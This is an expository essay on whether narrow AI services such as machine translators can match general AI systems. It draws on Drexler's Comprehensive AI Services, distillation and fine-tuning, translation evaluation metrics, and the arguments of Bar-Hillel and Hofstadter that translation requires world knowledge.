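# Whether narrow AI services can match general AI systems at their own task, and the evidence from machine translation

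## What "narrow", "general" and "match" mean

A narrow AI service is an AI system offered for one kind of task, such as translating text. A general AI system handles many kinds of task. A chatbot built on a large language model, for example, can write code, plan a trip or summarise a contract. Writers on AI disagree about whether a narrow service can match a general system, meaning do its one task as well as the general system does. If it can, a society could get most of what it wants from very capable AI by building many separate services, without needing a general system. If it can't, narrow services will fall behind on demanding work, and anyone who wants the best work will use general systems and take on whatever risks those bring.

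Both camps use machine translation as their test case. The task is clearly bounded, since it only turns text in one language into text in another, but it draws on broad knowledge of the world. "The minister tabled the bill" means that the minister put the bill forward in London and something close to the opposite in Washington, and a dictionary can't show which meaning is intended. Researchers have also measured translation quality for decades, which isn't true of most tasks that AI now performs. Part of the disagreement, though, comes from loose use of the words "narrow" and "match".

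### Three senses of "narrow"

A system is narrow in function if people use it for one kind of task. It is narrow in knowledge if it has little world knowledge, meaning facts and common sense about people, things and events rather than vocabulary and grammar. It is narrow in training if its developers trained it only on examples of the task. A system can be narrow in one of these ways but not the others, as a comparison of three translation systems from different decades shows.

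| System | Function | Knowledge | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather-bulletin translator, 1970s | Narrow: one type of document | Narrow: the words and phrases of forecasts | None: people wrote the rules by hand |
| Neural translator, 2016 | Narrow: translation, on any subject | Middling: whatever facts its examples happened to carry | Narrow: translated sentences |
| Translation model built on a large language model, 2026 | Narrow: translation, with instructions on style and format | Broad | Broad first, then narrow |

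The neural translator of 2016 learned from parallel text, which is the same text in two languages, such as parliamentary proceedings, United Nations documents and film subtitles. It picked up some facts from these millions of sentence pairs, though its developers did not set out to teach it any. The 2026 model began as a general language model, which its developers then turned into a translator.

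The 2026 model is narrow in its function but not in its knowledge or training, so people who agree on every fact about it can still disagree about whether it is a narrow system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which made the best-known case for specialised services, kept these senses apart. One of its headings reads "Bounding task focus does not require bounding world knowledge". Evidence that translators need world knowledge therefore counts against services that are narrow in knowledge, but not by itself against services that are narrow only in function.

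### How a general model becomes a specialist

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is trained on a very large collection of text. Given a stretch of that text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p(next token | text so far) over the collection. The model learns grammar this way. It also learns facts without anyone entering them by hand, because a model whose parameters encode the capital of Australia is better at continuing sentences about it. It gains some ability to translate too, since the collection contains many languages. A foundation model is a model that developers train once in this way on broad data and then adapt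 to many tasks.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples for a chosen task, in this case source texts paired with good translations. Google made TranslateGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 3, a general model, in sizes of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), this took 200,000 training steps with 64 examples in each. Google then added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes translations, automatic scorers grade them, and training makes highly graded translations more probable. Further training can be much larger than the word "fine-tuning" suggests. *Hy-MT2* (Zheng, Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent trained a general model on about a trillion tokens of translation-related text before making finer adjustments.

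Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. A common measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_teacher(w) · log [ p_teacher(w) / p_student(w) ],

with the sum running over every possible next token w. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a single correct answer does: if the teacher gives 60 per cent to "postponed" and 35 per cent to "delayed", the student's training can reflect that either word will do. In one stage of the *Hy-MT2* recipe the student writes its own translation, and a teacher built on one of Tencent's general models, working from several candidate translations, supplies the probabilities that the student ought to have given at each step. Nothing in this stage rewards the student for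 copying how the teacher writes code or plays chess.

If a distilled specialist translates as well as the generalist it learned from, nobody has to run a general system for each translation, but someone still has to build one to train the specialist.

In thinking mode, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The extra text costs money because the model does a full round of computation for every token it writes. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computation for one translation as 2 × active parameters × tokens written, where active parameters are those the model uses for any one token. By that formula, a model with 3 billion active parameters performs about 0.9 trillion operations to write a 150-token translation, and 9 trillion if it first writes 1,350 tokens of reasoning.

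Real bills show the same effect. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) lists what it cost to translate one large test set with various language models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning switched on, wrote 16.4 million tokens and cost about $251, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3.5 million tokens and cost about $32. The price per token also differed, but most of the gap comes from the length of the output.

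### What would count as a match

"The specialist matches the generalist" can mean at least three things.

- Equal quality with no limit on cost. Each system runs at its best setting, however slow or expensive, and the results are equally good.
- Equal quality at the same cost per use. Each system gets the same budget for a page, and the results are equally good.
- Quality above the level a user needs. The specialist is good enough for the purpose, and anything better would be wasted on it.

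Suppose, with invented numbers, that human readers score translations from 0 to 100. A specialist scores 86 at one cent a page and has no slower, better setting. A generalist scores 80 at one cent a page and 92 in thinking mode at twenty cents a page. The specialist scores six points lower than the generalist if there is no limit on cost, but six points higher if the limit is one cent a page. The specialist is good enough for a company that needs a score of 85, which would gain nothing from the generalist's extra points, but not for a court that needs 90.

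The result of an equal-cost comparison also goes out of date fastest. If the price of the generalist's thinking mode fell to one cent, the specialist would go from six points ahead to six points behind, even though neither system had improved at translating. Cost per use also leaves out the cost of building the system, which is far higher per user for a service with a thousand users than for one with a billion.

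*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) gives human graders a 0–100 scale and describes each band mostly by how much work remains for an editor. A translation at 85 or above needs little or no proofreading. At 65 to 80 it needs light proofreading, at 45 to 60 substantial revision, and at 25 to 40 a major rewrite. At 20 or below, the text has to be translated again from scratch.

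A system can average above the threshold and still fall below it on some pages. Kocmi and colleagues found that for most passages at least one of the systems they tested scored 90 or more, but even the best single system for a language often scored below 90 on individual passages. A user who needs every page to be good therefore needs a stricter test than one who cares about the average.

### How people and programs score translations

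Much of the evidence comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006. Its organisers publish source texts that have no public translation yet. Research teams and companies submit their systems' translations, and the organisers add translations from popular language models and online services. The 2025 conference covered 60 systems in total. WMT also runs a "constrained" track for models that have fewer than 20 billion parameters and are published for reuse, so that small open systems can be compared with one another. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that human graders marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems at the 2026 conference (WMT26).

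The oldest kind of automatic metric still in wide use counts word overlap. BLEU calculates what share of the system's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in a human reference translation. It multiplies the four shares together, takes the fourth root, and applies a penalty if the system's text is too short. BLEU takes little compute, but it does not measure meaning. If the reference is "The meeting was put off until Monday", the wrong translation "The meeting was not put off until Monday" shares seven words with it, while the fine translation "They postponed the meeting to Monday" shares only three. A similar metric, chrF, compares sequences of characters instead of words, which works better for languages whose words change their endings.

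Learned metrics such as COMET are neural networks trained on past human scores. They take the source text, the system's translation and usually a reference translation, and predict the score a person would give. Some versions don't use a reference, which researchers call quality estimation.

More recently, researchers have used large language models to judge translations. The prompt contains the source, the translation and a request for a score or a list of errors. The judge that Tencent used in training *Hy-MT2* starts at 100, takes off 10 to 20 points for each major error and 2 to 5 for each minor one, and gives zero to any output in the wrong language.

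That scheme imitates human grading under Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. A professional marks each faulty stretch of text, rates the error as major or minor, and assigns it to a category such as mistranslation or grammar. A formula then computes a score from the marks. Error Span Annotation, or ESA, is quicker. The grader marks major and minor errors without categories, then gives the passage a score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors still in view. Zouhar and colleagues found that showing graders three systems' translations of the same text side by side, instead of one at a time, cut the grading time per passage from 78 seconds to 54.

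Human scores are noisy. In that same experiment, two graders who scored the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average. At WMT25, the correlation between graders ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic down to 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. The organisers therefore average around 400 scores per system and language, and treat two systems as tied unless a statistical test separates them. So "equal quality" at WMT means that the graders' scores did not reveal a difference, and a gap of about a point is often too small to count as one.

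### Why automatic and human rankings can disagree

Researchers also grade the metrics by checking how closely each one agrees with human scores. *Hy-MT3* reprints WMT26's results for the main language pairs. In ranking whole systems, a BLEU variant scored 0.885 out of 1, chrF 0.890 and the 2022 version of COMET 0.862, while judges built on the newest language models reached about 0.92. The gap was wider on single passages, where the BLEU variant scored 0.57, COMET 0.61 and the best judges about 0.74. A judge built on an older language model, Llama 3.3, did worse than chrF on both tasks. These metrics are decent at separating good systems from bad ones, but less reliable for deciding whether two strong systems are equal.

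The most serious problem arises when developers use a metric to build a system and someone then ranks the system with the same metric or a similar one. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls this metric interference. It happens when a metric supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, as with TranslateGemma, or when a system generates many candidate translations and a metric picks the output. The system's output then drifts towards whatever the metric overrates, and its score rises faster than its quality. This bias particularly matters when comparing specialists with generalists, because developers of a translation system have much more reason to tune it to translation metrics than developers of a general chat model do.

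Some metrics also give more credit for preserving the meaning, and others for natural prose. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) compared two learned metrics and found that one did better than the other under WMT's usual test, but worse when the test gave meaning and naturalness equal weight.

A metric that rewards closeness to a human reference translation will penalize a system that improves on that translation. At WMT25, graders put the human translation in the top group for only six of fifteen language pairs. Metrics that work without a reference avoid this problem, but they usually receive no label for the target language, so they can fail to penalize a translation into Modern Standard Arabic when the user asked for Egyptian Arabic.

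Human error marking is also incomplete because it counts only faults, so a flat translation without mistakes can score as high as a beautiful one. A researcher reviewed some of WMT25's Serbian translations again and also marked passages with especially natural, idiomatic phrasing. The system with the most such passages was in the middle of the official table.

WMT's organisers still trust human evaluation more than automatic metrics. In 2025 they published an automatic ranking before the human one, but *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own outputs. For 2026 they planned to release no automatic ranking in advance and to have people grade every submission except obviously broken ones.

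## The case that specialised services are enough

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, when most writing on very capable AI pictured a single agent. This agent, usually called an artificial general intelligence or AGI, would learn, plan, pursue goals in the world and rewrite itself to become more capable. Drexler instead proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model in which general capability comes from a growing collection of services, including some that develop new ones. He argued that such a collection would be safer than a single agent and at least as competent. Machine translation offers a test of the claim about competence.

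### Learning ability is not competence

People call both a child who learns quickly and an expert who does difficult work well intelligent. Humans develop these two abilities together, so we rarely need to distinguish them, but Drexler points out that one can exist without the other. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming long-term memories, the engineer could still solve the problem at hand, and nobody would call the solution unintelligent.

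AI developers routinely separate learning a task from performing it. They run a learning procedure on a lot of data and then release the result as a fixed program. The program that translates a web page doesn't contain the procedure that trained it, and it doesn't have to learn anything from the page. To improve the translator, developers can pool the experience of every running copy, train a new version centrally and send it out.

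Developers can use a general learning procedure to build specialised products without giving those products a general ability to learn. They can build a translator, a route planner and a theorem prover, none of which can do the others' work. Even a general procedure doesn't supply a particular skill until someone trains a system in that skill, using data, time and computing power. A system therefore doesn't need to be able to learn everything to be good at a task as hard as translation. This doesn't settle how broad the system's training has to be, which is a harder question.

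### What optimising for a task removes

Engineers who want the fastest possible car take out the passenger seats. Drexler uses a comparison of this kind to argue that strong optimisation narrows a system, where other writers had assumed that it would make the system more powerful in every direction. His reasoning fits in a line of algebra. Suppose developers choose the system s that maximises

Q(s) − λ · C(s),

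where Q is the quality of the translations, C is the computing power the system uses, and λ is the weight that the developers put on cost. An ability to plan routes for delivery vans adds to C and nothing to Q, so the developers do better without it.

The strength of this pressure depends on λ. If λ is zero, there is no pressure to remove the extra ability, and a company that already owns a general model may find it cheaper to leave it in than to remove it. Drexler answers that developers who want a more focused system can set the weight on computing above its real price. That would work, but the focus would then come from a deliberate decision rather than from competition alone.

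The argument also covers only abilities that don't help with the task, and it isn't obvious which those are. Even arithmetic, which seems unrelated to translation, helps when a recipe is in ounces and the client wants grams. Optimisation keeps whatever helps, so we can't infer from it alone whether the best translator has few abilities or many.

### A translator may know everything

Drexler describes a machine translation system as a function of type string → string, which takes in text, returns text and then stops. This description limits what the system does but not what knowledge it may use. He says deep knowledge of psychology, philosophy, history, geophysics, chemistry and engineering could improve a translation.

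In Drexler's account, a narrow translation service can draw on much more than a dictionary and a grammar. He wrote that as translation improved there would be "strong incentives to incorporate broader and deeper world knowledge". Evidence that good translation takes common sense and wide reading therefore confirms one of his predictions.

Drexler's evidence came from Google's neural translators of 2016 and 2017. One of them handled twelve language pairs with 278 million parameters, no more than an earlier model had used for a single pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Researchers looked at the numbers the network computed between reading a sentence and writing its translation. These numbers were similar only when the sentences had the same meaning, whatever language they were in. Drexler concluded that the network represented meaning in a form largely independent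 of any one language.

In another Google design, the mixture of experts, a small routing network sends each piece of text to a few subnetworks, or "experts", out of a pool of thousands. Because most of the pool is idle at any moment, developers could add knowledge without a matching rise in the computation per word, and Google built a model with 137 billion parameters this way. Drexler suggested that developers might train some experts on chemistry, others on history and others on mathematics, so that a translator working on a history of chemistry could use several at once. He expected the boundaries between experts to be soft, since developers would draw them to improve performance and would have no reason to keep any expert from learning the others' subjects.

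In 2019 this last step was a conjecture. The expert modules in Google's model had specialised in features of syntax and meaning, and nobody had shown that they could hold a chemist's knowledge. Machine translators later acquired broad knowledge, but mostly because developers started from general language models rather than adding expert modules to a translator.

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the idea in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report (2019). He imagines a superintelligent Google Translate that knows hundreds of languages, catches subtleties that native speakers miss and handles multilingual puns easily. It would still be a translation app, with no goal of taking over the world or even of getting better at translating. Whether a bounded task makes a system safe is a separate dispute. Alexander also draws an analogy with machines. Evolution had to fit running,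 lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than the body can.

The analogy suits abilities that interfere with each other. A crane gains nothing from a high top speed. Knowledge is different, because knowing chemistry helps a translator of chemistry textbooks and would also help a tutor or a laboratory assistant. If most hard tasks draw on the same large stock of knowledge, separate services will be much more alike internally than a car and a crane are.

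### Many services together

A translation service can have broad knowledge and still only translate, so Drexler needs a further argument that specialised services can together provide general capability. He bases it on the division of labour. No organisation trains every employee in organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Different people can learn these subjects in parallel because most of each subject can be learned without the others. A manager who coordinates the four specialists at a chemical plant needs some knowledge of each field, but far less than the specialists have. Drexler expects AI to benefit from the same division of labour. Society needs the ability to add new services, but no single service needs every skill.

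He also sketches how such a collection could find the right service for a request. Deep learning systems commonly represent things as vectors, meaning lists of numbers, arranged so that similar things have vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| |s|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. If t represents a task and s a service, a dispatcher can send the task to the service with the highest cosine. Each service then covers a region of the "task space", as a tile covers part of a floor, and a broad service is a large tile. A request that falls in a gap between tiles goes to a service that builds services, which takes longer and costs more the first time. Drexler notes that the retailer Alibaba already used this kind of lookup to match products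 with customers by the billion.

Alibaba's system is good evidence that a dispatcher could find the nearest service quickly, but not that the service would be any good or that a chain of services could do a job that closely mixes several fields. Drexler's case for specialists depends on the bodies of knowledge being loosely connected. He supports it partly with the mixture-of-experts translator, whose subnetworks learned a division of work that nobody had specified. But its developers trained those subnetworks together as parts of one model. The example shows that specialisation can help inside a system, but specialisation alone would not be enough for a society of separately built services.

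Scott Alexander raises a related doubt on Slate Star Codex about tasks with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People handle these tasks with common sense drawn from thousands of other domains. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that such work may need a system that has a fairly complete model of the world, can reason across many domains and can learn on the job, but maintains that this system would still be a service.

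That reply preserves the theory by defining "service" very broadly. Drexler openly says that the "C" in CAIS by definition amounts to the "G" in AGI. A comprehensive collection includes services that coordinate the others and present them to the user as a seamless whole, so no AGI could do anything outside it. This makes the general claim hard to refute, but a poor guide to whether any particular service will be narrow in a sense that interests a sceptic.

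CAIS predicts little benefit from systems that perform many different tasks, but substantial benefit from general building blocks, which developers can use to improve every service. If a hospital bought an agent with a broad understanding of the world and used it only for surgery, CAIS implies that a specialised surgical system would do better, so the hospital would have wasted its money. Machine translation shows the benefit of general building blocks. Older translation programs used components that people had designed for language, such as parsers that worked out the grammatical tree of each sentence. Google replaced such components with neural networks trained end to end, an approach that also works for images and speech. This change is consistent with CAIS because it made the method for building translators more general.

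### The existence argument

There is a shorter route to the conclusion that services can match general systems, and it needs no forecast about the economy.

1. Suppose a general system G translates at a certain quality and cost.
2. Put G behind an interface that accepts a source text and a target language, adds a fixed instruction to translate, and returns only the translation.
3. People can use the result only for translating, so it is a narrow service.
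4. For any text, the service returns what G would have returned under the same instruction, with the same quality and at practically the same cost.
5. Hence some narrow service translates as well as G, and the same construction works for any other task with a clear boundary.

One can put this as an inequality. Let Q(x) be the quality of system x on the task. Every general system has a restricted version among the services, so

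max Q(services) ≥ max Q(general systems).

Drexler's report contains the parts of this argument, though he doesn't set it out in this form. He argues that any technology able to produce an AGI could more easily produce services, and that extracting a skill from a trained system can be easier than learning it from experience. He also lists distillation as one way developers can limit what a system contains.

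The argument is sound and almost trivial. No result from a translation contest could overturn it, because a generalist that won would prove that an equally good service was possible. Its one weakness is the phrase "a clear boundary". G might translate a contract better if it could ask the client a question or look up a statute. The service's interface must then allow questions and searches too, and each addition makes the service a little less narrow.

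Distillation can produce a more specialised service than an interface to the general system can, since the student can lack the teacher's other skills. But the student is less certain to match the teacher at the task, because it may be too small or its developers may not have enough examples. Only measurement can show how close it comes.

The five steps prove that the service they construct matches G in function. But the service has all of G's knowledge and training, so the steps give no reason to think that a system with narrower knowledge or training would do as well. Someone who believes that first-rate translation requires general intelligence can accept every step and reply that the service uses general intelligence behind its interface.

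An experiment with small neural networks shows that there can be a gap between function and training. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses an artificial task built from strings of ones and zeros. In each of four simple subtasks, the network must determine whether the number of ones in that subtask's own four positions, out of 64, is odd or even. In the compound task, it must determine the same for all sixteen positions together. The network isn't given the relevant positions and has to learn them in training.

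The researchers trained 40 networks on the compound task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They trained another 40 on an equal mixture of the compound task and the four simple ones, and 27 of these learned the compound task within the same total, even though only a fifth of their examples were of that task. The likely reason is that a network with the mixed training learns the four simple tasks first and then combines their answers. A simple task involves finding four positions out of 64, which can be chosen in about 635,000 ways. The compound task involves finding sixteen, which can be chosen in about 490 trillion ways, and because a guess with fifteen right and one wrong does no better than chance, a network trained on that task alone has no partial answers to build on.

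In this experiment, narrow training failed to produce a narrow skill that a network with broader training could supply. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and they point out that developers can train a self-driving car without a large collection of text. The experiment shows that broad training can be necessary, but not how often. Finding out whether translation requires it means looking at machine translation systems themselves.

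The same researchers also studied how to make a narrow system from a broad one using pruning, which deletes the parts of a trained network that matter least to the chosen task. In their small networks, the wanted and unwanted skills often shared neurons. After they pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back some of the unwanted one. An additional round of training that pushed whole groups of connections towards zero separated the skills more cleanly. In tests on handwritten digits and on language models, pruning tended to produce better small specialised models than distillation or training from scratch, though the researchers present this finding as tentative. A developer who wants a service with narrow knowledge can therefore prune a general model, but some unwanted skills may remain.

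### The argument from human specialisation

In a more recent defence of specialists, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people are not general intelligences. In their view, evolution shaped us for the tasks that mattered to survival, and we mistake that range for generality because we can't perceive what lies outside it. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, who would lose to a program that is not especially hard to write. By their account, Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and humans are bad at chess. If humans achieved so much as specialists, AI doesn't need generality to be useful either.

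Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind objected to this view in December 2025, before the paper appeared, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. A brain, like a Turing machine, is general in a weaker sense. With enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that brains never have enough time, memory or attention, and that within these limits we handle only a small fraction of the possible problems.

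The reply proves less about AI services than it may seem to, because no system can solve "every computable problem". The dispute over translation concerns a much smaller range, the tasks that people actually want done. A system could do most of those tasks and still fail at almost all the problems a mathematician could define.

The paper's more direct argument is about limited resources. It cites David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that every learning or search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. One method can therefore beat another on some problems only by doing worse on others. The paper also argues that if a system divides a fixed amount of effort E evenly among n tasks, each task gets E/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Another problem is negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a model worse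 at another because the two compete for the same parameters or pull them in opposite directions. The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry, and its model of success is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

These arguments are weaker for translation than for laundry. The theorem averages over all possible problems, most of which have no learnable structure, whereas the tasks people care about overlap a great deal. The budget argument assumes that the specialist and the generalist have the same E, and that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Chemistry and the translation of chemistry textbooks do share one, so experiments are needed to show whether training on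 both helps or hurts.

They also deny that their view conflicts with the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. They say that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still gain from working only on proteins. This distinction is fair and resembles the one between general building blocks and general agents.

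The paper argues that AI researchers should aim for adaptability, measured by how fast a system learns new tasks. In Drexler's terms, that is a standard for the process of developing AI services rather than for the services themselves, and a collection of services that could quickly build a good new one would do well by it. On the performance of the finished product, the paper concedes that a system that handles both protein folding and laundry might keep up with the protein specialist if it recovered specialisation internally, for example by routing each job to a dedicated part of itself. Some large language models already use such routing, and a model of that kind could be specialised internally but sold as a generalist.

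## The case that the best work in one field takes general intelligence

The view that a good translator needs a general mind is almost as old as machine translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, began working on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1951 and organised the field's first conference the next year. In *Machine Translation* (1953), he wrote that accurate translation without human help would take storage for trillions of bits, programs that could learn, or some of both. Either way, the machine would have to "resemble a human being in versatility". *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) gives his full argument, which is based on a six-word sentence.

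### "The box was in the pen"

In a short story, a boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. French uses *stylo* for the first and *parc* for the second, so a translator has to choose. People who know English choose the playpen, usually without noticing the ambiguity.

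The grammar of the sentence doesn't favour either meaning. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver, whose memorandum started much of the early research, suggested settling a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring their own knowledge to the text. A program that only registers which words occur near each other can't tell "The pen was in the inkstand" from "The inkstand was in the pen". It might get John's story right because "toy" often appears near "playpen", but Bar-Hillel expected any rule of that sort to fail on the next example.

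The reader can tell which pen is meant by knowing that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Macklovitch (1995), looking back at the argument, added that the reader must also reason that an object inside another is the smaller of the two.

One can write the reader's judgement as odds:

odds of playpen, given the sentence = odds of playpen beforehand × P(box inside | playpen) / P(box inside | writing pen)

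Suppose, with invented numbers, that "pen" means the writing instrument fifty times as often as it means a playpen, and that writers are ten thousand times as likely to describe a box as being in a playpen as in a writing pen. The odds are then (1/50) × 10,000, or 200 to 1 in favour of the playpen. A dictionary with word counts could supply the 1/50, but the 10,000 comes from knowing about boxes and pens.

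Bar-Hillel's argument runs as follows.

1. A high-quality translation is as good as a qualified human translator's.
2. Ordinary texts contain sentences whose correct translation depends on facts about the world that the text doesn't state.
3. To translate those sentences reliably, a machine would need the facts and an ability to draw conclusions from them.
4. No machine can have that knowledge and that ability.
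5. So no machine can produce high-quality translations without human help.

Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occur, and granted that an article might contain none. The argument holds as long as they sometimes occur. If one sentence in a hundred is of this kind and a program guesses right on half of them, a book of 5,000 sentences will contain 25 mistranslations. The demonstration was an appendix to a survey of the field. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) warned that such mistakes are dangerous in smooth, grammatical output because readers have little sign of them. Bar-Hillel therefore wanted researchers to work on partnerships between machines and human editors.

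### A pronoun that takes common sense

The English word "it" can be hard to translate into French, where every noun has a gender and the pronoun has to agree with it. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy (*un trophée*, masculine), so the French pronoun is *il*. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase (*une valise*, feminine), and the pronoun becomes *elle*. Neither English adjective indicates gender, so a translator chooses the pronoun by knowing that things don't fit when they are too large or their container is too small.

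The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 using such pairs to test machines for understanding. He named them Winograd schemas, after an example in Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis. Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, points out that Winograd's original example was about translation. In one version, city councilmen refuse a group of women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, and in the other, because "they" advocated it. The French for "they" is *ils* if it refers to the councilmen and *elles* if it refers to the women.

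A proper Winograd schema must not be solvable by simple word association. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that fails this requirement, in which a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" appear together so often that a program could answer correctly just by counting co-occurrences.

When Davis tested the leading translation programs in July 2016, they couldn't resolve the pronouns in Winograd schemas. They also failed on much easier sentences, such as "The girls sang a song and they danced." Google, Bing and Yandex all translated "they" as the masculine *ils*, although it refers to the girls. Davis thought the Romance languages might lose grammatical gender before AI learned to solve the schemas.

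### Translation as an "AI-complete" problem

Some researchers call translation "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could do it well only if it could do everything else that takes human intelligence. The term is modeled on "NP-complete" from the theory of computation. A problem in the class NP is NP-complete if an efficient method for solving it would yield an efficient method for every other problem in the class. "AI-complete" has no equally precise definition that researchers agree on.

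Still, one can build something like the required conversion for translation. Davis observes that whenever the target language demands a distinction that the source language leaves out, someone can write a sentence in which only background knowledge, on any subject, supplies it. An example is "Paul bet that 8,051 is a prime number and Anna bet that it isn't. The winner was delighted." French has *le gagnant* for a man who wins and *la gagnante* for a woman, so the translator has to work out that 8,051 is 83 × 97 and that Anna won. The bet could instead be about a yes-or-no question from law or chemistry. A program that could correctly translate every such sentence could therefore answer every such question.

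But this only shows that translation is hard in the worst case. Clients pay for ordinary cases, and they don't expect a translator to factor numbers. Kocijan and colleagues discuss a detective puzzle that other researchers had recast as a pronoun problem, and they see no advantage in this over asking the question directly. To show that ordinary professional translation takes general intelligence, one would have to show that ordinary texts are full of such puzzles from every field, which Bar-Hillel never claimed.

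People have also misjudged which tasks require general intelligence. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo starts from the observation that several "grand challenges" in AI, including chess, were solved by systems far less general than people had expected.

### Hofstadter's tests of Google Translate

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who also translated Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, revived the argument in *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), an essay for The Atlantic written after Google had switched to neural networks. He gave the program a short English passage about a couple who own two of everything, including his car and her car. French possessives agree with the thing owned, so both cars came out as *sa voiture* and the contrast disappeared. Hofstadter then wrote a French version that specified each owner's sex, but Google Translate turned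 it back into English with every owner male.

Hofstadter traces this failure to the same cause as Bar-Hillel's. The program lacked what people know about couples, rivalry and embroidered towels. In a German passage about Vienna after the First World War, it translated a word for female scholars as "scientists", in a sentence whose point was that universities excluded women. A phrase in a Chinese memoir reads literally as "south book room go walk". Hofstadter didn't understand it either, but he searched the web and found that it meant an aide who helped a Qing dynasty emperor draft official statements.

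A friend suggested to Hofstadter that a million or a billion times as much data might fix such errors. He disagreed, because more data would still only relate words to other words, and understanding requires ideas. He thought a machine could understand in principle, since he regards the brain as a machine and rejected the philosophical view that silicon is the wrong material for meaning. But he expected machines to translate admirably only once they were "as filled with ideas, emotions, and experiences as human beings are".

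Hofstadter asked for much more than Bar-Hillel did, since knowing the size of a playpen doesn't take emotions. They also had different texts in mind. Hofstadter said in an interview for Quartz's *Q&A* that a translation of an artistic and beautiful text should be artistic and beautiful in the same manner. Bar-Hillel was writing about scientific papers, and said in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) that he wasn't qualified to discuss literature. A specialized translation system could therefore be good enough for a chemistry journal and still not meet Hofstadter's standard.

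In 2023 Hofstadter returned to the subject in The Atlantic's *Learn a Foreign Language Before It's Too Late*. He still found frequent blunders, but now granted that someone who knows no Chinese can produce fluent Chinese with a click. He called the result "slick but soulless". His complaint is still partly about quality, since he doubted that a device without humour or irony could carry over a speaker's jokes and wordplay. But much of it is that translation replaces the writer's own words, which even a gifted human translator would do. He had written condolence letters in Italian to a friend's family, and he valued them because the words were his own.

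### How the knowledge got into the machines

Both camps now accept that translators need world knowledge. Bar-Hillel's claim that machines couldn't have this knowledge fared much worse.

When colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing facts, Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia" and called the idea "utterly chimerical". His reason was that people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. If you know that there are eight chairs in a room, you also know that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. But human brains are finite, and Bar-Hillel himself says that we infer these facts instead of storing them, so their number is no obstacle for a machine that can make inferences. His remaining objection was that nobody in 1960 had a serious proposal for making a machine infer things as people do. That accurately described the research at the time,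 but it can't support the survey's much stronger claim that high-quality automatic translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

The survey said that machines which couldn't learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word" would never translate well consistently, which left open whether learning machines could. Two years later Bar-Hillel dismissed speculation about learning machines as premature at best. Such machines were eventually built, and his 1953 guess about storage wasn't far off. At 16 bits each, the 27 billion parameters of the largest TranslateGemma model take up about 0.43 trillion bits.

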